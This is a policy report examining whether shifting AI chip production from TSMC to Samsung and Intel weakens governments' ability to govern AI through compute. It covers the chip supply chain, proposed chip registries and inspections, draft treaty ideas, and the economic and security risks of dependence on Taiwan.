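# Foundry diversification away from TSMC and its effect on compute-based AI governance

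## How AI chips are made and why governments could control them there

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips and data centres that supply its computing power, or "compute". Governments already do this to a limited extent. The United States, for example, restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. More ambitious proposals would have governments register every advanced chip, post inspectors in the factories, or require chipmakers to add functions that let an outside party check what a chip is doing. Nearly all of these proposals depend on the fact that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines and memory from a handful of other companies.

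AI developers have begun to place or negotiate orders with TSMC's rivals, chiefly Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. In this report, "foundry diversification" means dividing production among several companies in this way. Chip manufacturing has several parts, and how much diversification matters to governments depends on which of them move.

### One chip from design to data centre

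OpenAI (2026) unveiled its Jalapeño chip in June with the American chip company Broadcom. Jalapeño is a convenient example because several outsiders have since described it in detail. It is a custom accelerator, an AI chip that a company designs for its own workloads instead of buying general-purpose processors from Nvidia. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is another. Jalapeño handles inference, the running of finished models, while OpenAI still trains new models on other chips.

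OpenAI's engineers chose the architecture, meaning how the chip would divide its area and power among arithmetic, memory access and networking. AI developers commonly hire a design-services firm to help turn the architecture into a physical layout of billions of transistors. Broadcom did this for OpenAI and has long done it for Google. Marvell and Alchip do similar work for Amazon, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

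The layout has to suit a particular process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as "3nm", "2nm" or "18A". These numbers once referred to the size of features on the chip but are now only labels. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that the manufacturer supplies a "process design kit" with the information designers need for a given process. Samsung and Intel therefore can't use a layout drawn with TSMC's kit without changes. If a customer wants two manufacturers to make the same product, which is called second-sourcing, it must pay for much of the layout work twice.

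Design ends with tape-out, when the design team hands the finished files to the manufacturer. OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about sixteen, starting from when OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024. The two figures are compatible because the nine months begin only with the first code that describes the circuit's logic, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Either would be quick. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, says in Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* that a company starting a design now would wait three years for silicon. A customer that changes manufacturers would face part of that wait again.

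Tape-out is also the last chance to add circuitry. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware that lets an outside party verify or limit the chip's use. Unless the mechanism is entirely in firmware, it has to be in the design files by tape-out.

The files go to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. A foundry runs several chip factories, called fabs. TSMC is the foundry for Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues report that it prints the main die (one bare rectangle of patterned silicon) on N3P, a variant of its 3nm node, and a separate input-output die on N3E. The fab starts with wafers, discs of very pure silicon that usually measure 300 mm across. It shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating, etches the material under the gaps in the pattern, and builds up the circuit layer by layer over hundreds of steps.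 The most advanced chips need EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

When a process is new, the foundry first makes small batches to test it, which is called risk production. It starts volume production once the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is high enough. Yield matters especially for AI chips because they are so big. Jalapeño's main die is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, roughly 26 by 33 mm, so even a perfect wafer holds fewer than eighty, and each defect can spoil a large piece of silicon. A regulator that counts the wafers leaving a fab therefore gets only an upper limit on the number of working accelerators.

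Technicians test the dies, and the packaging plant saws the wafer apart. The good dies then go to advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and memory stacks in one unit with very dense wiring. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked in layers right beside the processor. Each package of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip has six stacks, and TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026) relays Korean reports that they come from Samsung. If so, Samsung already supplies a large part of a chip whose processor TSMC makes.

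Jalapeño uses CoWoS, TSMC's family of packaging methods and the usual choice for leading AI accelerators. Intel's rival method, EMIB, links dies through small silicon bridges set in the base of the package. Instead of packaging chips itself, a foundry can send wafers to an OSAT, a contractor that packages and tests other companies' chips. The largest OSAT, ASE, has plants in Taiwan, China, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore, according to its customer AMD (2025).

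Testing continues after packaging because the parts are expensive. HBM can account for more than half the cost of the whole package, a manager at the test-equipment maker Advantest says in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test*. Memory makers therefore test their stacks before shipping them, since a bad stack found after assembly can waste everything joined to it. The complete package then goes through a final test and a system-level test, in which engineers run it on a card with realistic workloads.

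Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, helps assemble the packages into boards and racks. One tightly linked group holds 128 Jalapeño chips, and a wider network joins up to 2,048. The racks go to data centres run by Microsoft and other partners. OpenAI expected to install only a limited number of systems during 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expect most of the scheduled output at the end of 2027.

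A custom chip makes a developer less dependent on Nvidia, but OpenAI still relies on TSMC. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design their own chips, and Axios points out that they still compete for the same foundry capacity, packaging, memory and lithography machines.

### Why compute looked governable

The standard argument that governments could use this supply chain to govern AI comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes, and they credit Tim Hwang with an earlier sketch of the idea in 2018. The paper describes AI systems as built from data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost because they are information, but compute is physical, and the paper identifies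 four properties that make it easier to govern.

Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips, housed in buildings with conspicuous power and cooling equipment. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres were in the largest size class in 2023. They concede that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what runs in it.

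AI chips are excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else from it. A chip that is busy with one job also cannot do another at the same time. The paper contrasts chips with the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

An inspector can quantify compute by counting chips and measuring their operations per second, their memory and the speed of the links between them. Skilled people, by comparison, are very hard to quantify.

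Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues cite TSMC's roughly 90% share of the contract market for advanced nodes in 2020, ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, and the years and billions of dollars a new entrant would need. They say this concentration strengthens the other three properties.

The paper argues that these properties would let a government do three things. It could see more of what AI developers are doing, for instance through an international chip registry. It could also influence who gets compute, and enforce rules, for instance through physical limits on how many chips can be networked together. Its authors disagreed about which of these measures would be desirable, and the paper discusses the risks at length, including threats to privacy and an excessive concentration of power.

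Foundry diversification mainly affects one of the four properties, the concentration of the supply chain. An accelerator from Intel or Samsung would draw about as much power as one from TSMC and be just as easy to unplug and count, because these properties depend on the hardware. Concentration depends on the state of the industry, and Sastry and colleagues say that it could change and that governability could change with it. If chip production became less concentrated, a government might be less sure that it had found all the chips.

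That confidence is hard to get any other way. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it could name the owning company for 15.7 million. Epoch looked only at large sites and used public sources, so a government with legal powers would presumably do better, but it would still have to locate most of the chips. Because secret data centres are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend that verifiers follow chips out of the factory instead of searching for these sites. They add that developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites, which would make searching for big buildings even less useful.

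Chip manufacturing is what the field calls a chokepoint, a step that every product must pass through and that few actors control. A government could count the chips at this step, stop them, or require changes to them. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a scheme in which officials track each new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, and can halt production if tracking fails. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry with the bookkeeping that inspectors apply to nuclear material, and considers the registry more feasible because fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below 14nm as of 2023. All such schemes cover only new chips, not the millions that customers already own, which Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers much harder to track.

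### What "concentrated" assumes

For the purposes of control, the idea that the supply chain is concentrated combines four separate claims, though people usually treat concentration as a single property. Any one of the claims could be false while the others were true.

1. Producers are few. This would fail if Japan, South Korea and the United States spent the next fifteen years openly building a dozen new leading-edge foundries, each with a government inspector at the gate.
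2. Cooperating governments have authority over the producers. This would fail if one government with major fabs on its soil left the arrangement and stopped sharing production records, even though no new factory had opened anywhere.
3. New producers appear slowly and visibly. This would fail if an established chipmaker in an allied country converted lines that print phone processors to AI accelerators, and outsiders learned of it only when the chips shipped.
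4. Every chip passes a step where someone can count or alter it. This would fail if inspectors sat only in TSMC's packaging plants while finished wafers went straight from TSMC's fabs to outside packagers.

Something close to the last example may be happening. *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (TrendForce, 2026) relays press reports that the OSATs ASE and SPIL, backed by customers such as AMD, are building lines for the whole CoWoS process, and that these customers would have TSMC send completed wafers directly to the OSATs. Inspectors could respond by counting wafers as they leave the fab, which would leave them uncertain about yield, or by also placing people at the OSATs.

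The third claim looks safest for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. They are less sure about the longer run, because if developers learn to reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, an older, smaller fab that is easier to hide might be enough. Even so, they expect hidden data centres to become unmanageable before hidden fabs do.

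Most published statistics bear only on the first claim. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores each layer of the supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of the producers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174, while cloud computing scores 1,410. The packaging score is 90 squared, so it is only as reliable as the estimate that one firm does about 90% of the work. The index also does not measure which country that firm is in, how fast a rival could enter, or whether anyone could inspect its output.

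### Three changes that are easy to confuse

News about chip production "moving away from Taiwan" can refer to any of three developments, each relevant to different claims in the list above.

TSMC is building plants abroad. Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site, reports that the company's next two packaging plants, one in Taiwan and one in Arizona, should be complete in 2028 and will need at least another year to produce good yields. This kind of expansion adds fabs and jurisdictions but no new foundry companies. Its main effect on control is to give the American government direct authority over factories that it could previously influence only through export rules, diplomacy or pressure on suppliers.

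Customers are considering true diversification, to other companies in allied countries (those that cooperate with the United States on chip controls). In July 2026 Axios said Anthropic was reportedly in talks with Samsung about a chip of its own. A customer can also move only one production step. SemiAnalysis expects Google's TPU v9 to use EMIB-T, the newest version of Intel's packaging method, which would move the packaging whether or not wafer production moved too. Such moves weaken the first claim by adding producers. They may also complicate the fourth, since regulators would have to count chips at more places and use more than one company's records. The second claim still holds as long as the new producers' governments cooperate.

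China is building its own chip supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes large Chinese capacity in older process nodes and in assembly and testing, and a fast-growing domestic equipment and design industry, though constraints remain in several advanced segments. An accelerator that Chinese companies designed, fabricated and packaged with Chinese machines and memory would depend on no step that the US, Taiwanese or South Korean government controls. That would make the second claim false, and it could happen even if TSMC never lost a Western order. Sastry and colleagues list "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance, because a country that expects others to use a chokepoint against it has good reason to build a supply chain that avoids it.

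There are three main views on how the shift towards Samsung and Intel affects governments' control over AI chips. The first is that governments should keep production concentrated, because each additional producer is another one to monitor and could evade controls. The second is that dependence on TSMC is the greater danger, because a war, blockade or disaster in Taiwan could cut off both the chips and the means of controlling them. The third is that governments can keep control with two more foundries, because Samsung and Intel are subject to allied governments and need the same lithography machines as TSMC.

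## The case for keeping chip production concentrated

The people who most want chip production to stay concentrated think governments may one day need to slow or stop AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers argue that AI smarter than people at every task could cause human extinction. *The Closing Window* argues that major governments should keep the ability to restrict frontier development in case they come to see further development as an unacceptable risk. It does not call for a halt now. Barnett thinks preserving this ability would require relatively little today.

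The restrictions he has in mind come from a draft treaty he co-wrote, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), about a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. An unmonitored cluster would defeat the ban, so the coalition would have to account for every new chip.

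Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it actively. When new chips come from a few sources, they are easier to track, and inspectors have fewer plants to watch. Losing track of new chip production is one of fifteen ways he lists in which governments could lose the option of restraint. He rates it "difficult" to reverse, while he rates five others "almost impossible", including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. But it would make several of the others worse. For example, the more untracked chips there are, the more it would matter if developers learned to train a model across many small sites.

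Koopmanschap and Barten hold a similar view, but their argument depends less on TSMC alone. Packaging, memory and lithography are also concentrated, which would give governments several places to halt production.

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes much further and proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would give others time to intervene if a country broke the agreement, because rebuilding the supply chain might take a decade or more. They chose monitoring instead because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

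### Whether the view rules out Samsung and Intel

Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to stop fabrication spreading to "additional states". He says governments should, at a minimum, let the equipment go only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime. South Korea and the United States already have advanced fabs, so neither is an additional state. A new machine for an Intel fab in the United States would also meet the minimum, since a regime built on a US–China agreement can't exist unless the United States complies. Barnett doesn't discuss customers moving orders from TSMC to Samsung or Intel.

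His reasons support more concentration than he recommends. If monitoring is easier with fewer facilities, every new fab makes it harder, even in the friendliest country. Taken strictly, this argument counts against TSMC's own plants in Arizona as much as against Intel's.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter. It would presume approval for sales of AI chips between members, but not for sales of the equipment to make them. An executive council would have to approve each equipment transfer by consensus, even within one country, after weighing the risk that the recipient might divert the machines or leave the agreement. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so the treaty as drafted would let China block a shipment of lithography machines to Intel. The council could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips, so that no country could stockpile enough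 to race ahead after withdrawing. Under these rules, a foundry that won orders from TSMC would have trouble building the capacity to fill them.

### What another foundry costs a regulator

On this view, each extra foundry adds an inspection regime, a negotiation and a possible defector. Inspections increase with the number of sites, though, while negotiations and possible defections increase mostly with the number of governments.

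The inspection workload is the easiest to estimate. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what a regulator might have to do at the manufacturing stage: watch for new construction, control equipment and materials, check that a fab makes only authorised designs or stays under a production limit, and verify that new chips contain any required oversight functions. Most of this work has to be repeated at every site.

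Scher and colleagues compare inspecting chip production with enforcing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors at the gates of former missile plants weigh or x-ray departing vehicles. Chips are harder to inspect because their appearance reveals little about their function. An inspector would probably need design records and access to the production line, and both would be different at a second company.

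Still, Scher and Thiergart put the number of fabs that matter for AI chips at fewer than 20. The industry has fewer than two dozen plants below 14nm, and that count presumably already includes Samsung's and Intel's, so moving AI orders to them would change which plants need close attention more than how many exist. Inspecting three companies would cost more than inspecting one, but nothing in these papers suggests that monitoring would fail at 25 sites.

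Adding Samsung and Intel would not complicate the negotiations much either. The draft treaty starts monitoring when high-bandwidth memory and processors are fabricated. Two of the three memory makers are South Korean and the third is American, so both governments would have to take part even if TSMC made every processor. Taiwan is more awkward to include, but Scher and colleagues say that any agreement must deal with it because of TSMC. They suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound and accept inspections without being a formal party. Moving production to South Korea and the United States would make an agreement less dependent on that arrangement.

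The risk of defection is more serious. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a fab can make chips for many more. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join the agreement, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. Compliance by other countries would not make up for one such withdrawal. The same reasoning applies to the United States as to a new entrant. If Intel became a full substitute for TSMC, the United States could leave an agreement without losing access to new processors, and China would have reason to treat Intel's fabs as a means of breaking out of it. Intel would still need Dutch machines to expand, but not to keep its existing fabs running.

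### The argument from a closing window

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, adds a deadline to the case for concentration. Ansari calls the problem the "concentration dependency" and bases the argument on four premises.

1. Governments can enforce export controls, keep a chip registry and require oversight functions in chips because very few companies make advanced chips.
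2. The people who design such rules do not control how long this will last, and China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign chipmakers.
3. The strongest oversight functions, such as a tamper-resistant meter on the chip, need 18 months to 4 years of development. It would then take about 4 more years for enough of the new chips to come into use.
4. Concentration will have eroded by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or about 2036 on optimistic ones.

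Ansari concludes that development has to begin soon. Otherwise the functions will be ready only after governments have lost the leverage to require them.

The timing is tight if the premises are right. Work that began in April 2026, when the paper appeared, would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. In the fastest case, it would finish just before the pessimistic date. In the slowest, it would finish about two years after the pessimistic date and about two years before the optimistic one.

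The erosion that worries Ansari is the spread of capacity beyond "a small number of allied democracies". Ansari describes advanced manufacturing as already divided among TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and an order that moves from TSMC to Samsung stays inside that group. The argument is therefore mostly about China, and it gives little reason to oppose a second or third allied foundry.

The dates are the weakest part of the case. Ansari gives no calculation for 2032 or 2036, and the pessimistic date combines new fabs in restricted countries with progress in distributed training, which would happen regardless of the number of foundries. Algorithms would also become more efficient regardless. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a training run that occupied 100,000 chips today would need only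 about 400 of the same chips in five years. Dangerous training runs could therefore fit into clusters too small for governments to find, even if TSMC kept every advanced fab. Barnett and his colleagues accept this, which is why their plan also restricts AI research.

How soon China could catch up is disputed. In the comments on *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person who works on chip export policy thought that China could catch up significantly after 2035 but was much less likely to do so earlier. According to another reply, China would probably lack EUV machines for at least five more years. The post's author answered that heavy state investment could dent the lead over a decade, but conceded that the overall picture was unclear. The sources Ansari reviews are just as divided. One puts Chinese chipmaking "generations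 behind", while another describes Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. None of this supports 2032 in particular, and 2036 seems easier to defend.

Compute-based governance could still be possible even if chip production becomes less concentrated on schedule. A fully Chinese supply chain would let China ignore rules that others tried to impose on it, which would be a big loss. But the United States and its allies could still require oversight functions in every chip from TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and China could require the same of its own factories if it joined an agreement. Ansari also finds that domestic regulation can work with tools that cloud companies have or could soon introduce, such as usage records and customer identity checks, which don't depend on who makes the chips.

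The development times may also be too pessimistic. Scher and colleagues draw on the same underlying estimates and expect an ideal version to take two to five years, with less secure but workable versions possible in months. They think adding the functions to existing chips could take only one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips. As of late 2025, however, they knew of no significant progress towards any of this.

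Barnett says nobody knows how much proliferation would be too much, and that governments may recognise the threshold only after crossing it. He therefore argues that they should act early, and he avoids naming a date. This position is more defensible than a forecast of 2032, but it gives a government no way to judge whether one more fab matters.

Barnett would keep production concentrated mainly through export controls on equipment. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire because they push the rival country to innovate faster, while very loose ones are easy to evade. If the model is right, overly strict equipment controls would bring forward the Chinese supply chain that Barnett hopes to delay.

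### A single point of failure

The main objection to keeping chip production concentrated is that it preserves a single point of failure. Akimitsu, using a 2021 source, puts 92% of leading-edge processor fabrication in Taiwan, where a war or natural disaster could stop it. Concentration also preserves TSMC's market power. If governments discouraged rivals to TSMC to make monitoring easier, they would protect its prices and its influence over whose chips get made first.

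Barnett does not answer this objection. Scher and colleagues answer a related one, that a treaty with so much control over chips could help an authoritarian government. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it, and they suggest limiting the treaty's powers and sharing them among countries. Ansari accepts that chip-importing states will resist rules that let a few producing states switch off the importers' hardware, and also suggests sharing authority. Neither reply addresses supply interruptions or TSMC's power over its customers.

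Barnett could have made a better reply, which is that his recommendation limits which countries get chipmaking equipment but leaves customers free to choose any foundry within the allied group. Samsung and Intel could take a large share of TSMC's orders without breaching it. He would have to give up the idea that fewer facilities are always better, but given the inspection numbers above, this would be a small concession. The draft treaty could not be defended as easily in this way, because it would put new equipment under a joint US–Chinese veto.

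People who want AI development to slow down have reason not to welcome a chip shortage caused by a war between the United States and China. Barnett himself warns that such a war would make even basic diplomacy infeasible and could push both sides to build more advanced AI. The millions of chips already in data centres would also keep running during the war.

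## The case that dependence on TSMC is the greater danger

A war, blockade or earthquake could stop TSMC's production in Taiwan. Even without such a disruption, TSMC may build fewer factories than its customers need because it has no close rival. People who worry about either risk want Samsung and Intel to make more of the world's advanced chips.

### What losing Taiwan's output would cost

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output, and that a year-long blockade without a war would cost 5.3%.

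The model starts with 2024 factory capacity. Losing Taiwan would have removed 62% of the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) and 31% of less advanced ones. Bloomberg assumes that industries shrink in proportion to their supply of chips, since a car that lacks one chip can't be finished. Under a blockade, output of smartphones and other advanced electronics therefore falls by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics by 30%. Bloomberg then uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to trace the losses to suppliers such as metal producers. It also models lost trade and a shock to financial markets. Where an industry loses both chips and export sales, the model counts only the larger loss.

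The proportional rule is crude. Stockpiles would reduce the loss, but losing chips that nobody else can make would increase it, and Bloomberg puts the loss from a war above 15% if every chip-dependent industry stopped. The one-year duration is also a simplification. Bloomberg thinks a war would more plausibly last a few months and a blockade would end much sooner than a year. It considers both events unlikely for now. Rhodium Group's narrower blockade estimate leaves out second-order effects, sanctions and military escalation. Bloomberg doesn't model an earthquake, though it notes that Taiwan lies on geological fault lines. A severe enough earthquake would presumably cause the chip losses without the collapse in trade between the United States and China.

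The loss would be greater for AI than the 62% suggests. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) says that virtually all the chips that train and run the leading models come from Taiwan. Replacing them would be slow. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says in Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another year or two to reach full output. Those times are for an experienced chipmaker. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) predicts that alternative sources of supply will take decades to develop.

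Diversification would help most in a blockade, because chip shortages cause most of the damage in that scenario. Bloomberg assumes that a war would stop all trade between the United States and China and disrupt ports in South Korea and Japan. Samsung's Korean fabs might then struggle to import materials or ship chips. Intel's American fabs and the ones Samsung is building in Texas would be a safer backup.

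### Why governments pay for alternatives

American officials give supply security as their main reason for diversifying away from TSMC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that the concentration of high-end chipmaking in Taiwan was "the single biggest threat to the world economy". He put Taiwan's share at 97%. Mickle calls that figure a slight overstatement in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, an investigation for the New York Times. Mickle also describes a confidential 2022 report that the consulting firm McKinsey wrote for the American chip industry, with encouragement from Biden administration officials. It estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American economic output by 11% and Chinese economic output by 16%.

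Officials also have other reasons, such as the jobs and leadership in technologies "critical to our national security" that the State Department mentioned when it welcomed TSMC's latest American investment in November 2026, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). The subsidies were also too small to make the United States independent. The $39 billion programme was never meant to free it from the risk of losing Taiwan, according to ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, an interview with the former chief economist of the office that ran the programme.

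Customers have been the main obstacle. Mickle reports that chips made in the United States cost over 25% more, and Intel and Samsung had fallen behind TSMC technically. In 2023 the heads of the CIA and US national intelligence gave the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm a classified briefing on the danger, but the companies still placed no significant new orders for American-made chips. The government later cut its grants to Intel and Samsung by a combined $2.3 billion because the two companies couldn't find the customers their contracts required. A McKinsey partner told Mickle that executives expect a crisis to hurt their competitors equally, so none wants to be the only one paying for protection.

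The Trump administration has therefore tried compulsion. It took a stake in Intel, and in September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told chip executives to buy half their semiconductors from American plants or pay a 100% tariff. But TSMC's fabs in Arizona count towards that half, so a customer could comply without ordering anything from Intel or Samsung. The country would then be less exposed to a blockade but just as dependent on TSMC.

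South Korea and Japan have even more to lose from a war. In Bloomberg's model, their economies shrink by 23% and 14.7%, compared with 6.6% for the United States. South Korea also has a commercial interest in Samsung's success, and Japan is subsidising a new foundry, Rapidus.

### Whether TSMC builds too little

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, thinks the AI industry worries about the wrong TSMC risk. In *TSMC Risk* (Stratechery, January 2026), he argues that TSMC's caution has already done harm by slowing AI.

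His evidence is TSMC's capital spending, which rose sharply in 2021 and then stayed roughly flat, with small declines in 2023 and 2024. The big cloud companies responded to ChatGPT's release in late 2022 by greatly increasing their own spending. Because fabs take years to build, TSMC's restraint led to the chip shortage of 2025 and 2026. Wei himself said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.

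Thompson considers this behaviour rational. Almost all of a foundry's costs are buildings and machines, which it has to pay for whether or not orders arrive. TSMC faces years of losses and weak prices if it builds too much, but only forgoes some extra profit if it builds too little. A shortage, however, could cost its customers hundreds of billions of dollars in sales. By building cautiously, TSMC passes the risk of misjudging demand on to them.

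Customers can't solve this by asking TSMC for more fabs, because TSMC has already declined to take that risk. Thompson says only competition would change its incentives. If TSMC thought it could lose orders to Samsung or Intel, it would risk losing existing business as well as potential growth by building too little. The rival's fabs would also add to the world's capacity. He therefore wants the big customers to spend what it takes to make at least one rival viable, even though moving a chip to a new process takes years and the resulting chip may be worse. He doubts that companies will ever pay to insure against a war that may not happen, but they might pay to end a shortage, which would also reduce their dependence on Taiwan.

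TSMC's spending budget for 2026 was $52–56 billion when Thompson wrote. By October it had risen to $60–64 billion, about 50% more than in 2025, and the company had nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to *台积电法说会*, Zhang's report on its quarterly investor call. Wei said on the call that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. That sounds like a response to competition, as Thompson predicted. But demand for AI chips had also grown, and TSMC might have spent more even without rivals.

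The shortage has so far continued despite the extra spending. Park (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) cites supply-chain sources who said the company was using its bargaining power more openly. Park also reports that chipmaking equipment is scarce. If TSMC, Samsung and Intel are all bidding for the same machines, competition will add less capacity than Thompson expects, at least until the equipment makers expand.

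### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan see the world's dependence on its chips as protection. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Has the Shield Become a Snare?* credits Craig Addison with naming this idea the "silicon shield". The shield is supposed to make China hesitate to attack, because it would lose chips it needs, and to make the United States defend the island, because it can't do without those chips.

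If this is right, diversification makes Taiwan less safe. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, argued in Project Syndicate in 2022 that TSMC can move only so much production abroad before Taiwan loses its shield. Taiwan's government appears to agree. After TSMC announced a further $100 billion for its American plants in July 2026, the cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026).

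Some critics doubt that chips explain American support for Taiwan. A Taipei Times columnist (2025) calls the silicon shield a myth, because the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945 and the island has been a chip power for two decades at most. This history shows that Washington had other reasons to support Taiwan, but chips could still have strengthened its commitment. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries instead that the shield might work. He thinks TSMC's investment in Arizona could draw the United States into a war with a nuclear power, and that protecting fabs in Taiwan can't justify such a war.

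Others say the shield no longer deters China. American export controls have cut Chinese companies off from the best AI chips made in Taiwan, so China would lose little AI capacity if it stopped production there, while the United States would lose most of its supply. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that Chinese leaders might be tempted to stop production if they believed the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI. They stress that politics would still matter more to Beijing than chips.

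China still needs Taiwan's ordinary chips. The Australian Institute of International Affairs says that Taiwan supplies up to 60% of China's chip imports, and Bloomberg expects a war over Taiwan to cost China 11% of its output, a larger share than the United States would lose. The shield has probably weakened for AI chips and held up better for other chips.

Diversification could also make Taiwan less safe while it is under way, even if it makes Taiwan safer in the long run. Once the United States can get enough chips elsewhere, China gains less by cutting off Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that this gives China a reason to act before then, and they doubt that the United States will be meaningfully independent before 2030.

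In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, Thompson proposes making China dependent on Taiwan again in the meantime. He would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and place orders with TSMC, while tightening the ban on selling them chipmaking equipment. He accepts that this would speed up Chinese AI. It would also end the main way governments use the chip supply chain to control AI today.

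The debate may be about a distant prospect, since even TSMC's expansion is mostly in Taiwan. Zhang reports plans for 13 more advanced chip and packaging plants there and only five or six abroad. The Stimson Center thinks American fabs are unlikely to replace Taiwan's production in the foreseeable future.

### What a crisis would do to control over chips

Most of these writers don't discuss compute governance beyond export controls. Bloomberg and Chatham House focus on economic damage, and Thompson on chip supply and the risk of war. None of them considers what would happen to a chip registry, factory inspections or oversight functions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is an exception, because it also recommends that states track advanced chips and keep them from rogue actors. But its case for building fabs outside Taiwan is about competitiveness and security of supply. The argument that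 dependence on TSMC endangers compute governance has to be inferred from what these writers say about other subjects.

Suppose governments had built a registry on TSMC's production records and put inspectors in its Taiwanese plants. A blockade or war would stop the flow of new chips from those plants, and production would then grow wherever it could, in South Korea, the United States and China. If governments had never set up inspections at Samsung or Intel, they would probably not let new ones slow production during a shortage. Chinese factories would also make a larger share of the world's new AI chips. Governments could therefore lose in a week the leverage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects them to lose over about a decade.

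China could also capture the system instead of destroying it. An invasion is unlikely to achieve this. TSMC's former chairman Mark Liu has said that a war would leave the fabs inoperable, and Bloomberg adds that Washington might extend its export controls to a Taiwan under Chinese control, which could cut the fabs off from foreign machines and parts. A negotiated unification, which Bloomberg considers very improbable, would be more likely to leave the fabs working, and it would give Beijing authority over them, their records and any oversight functions added there.

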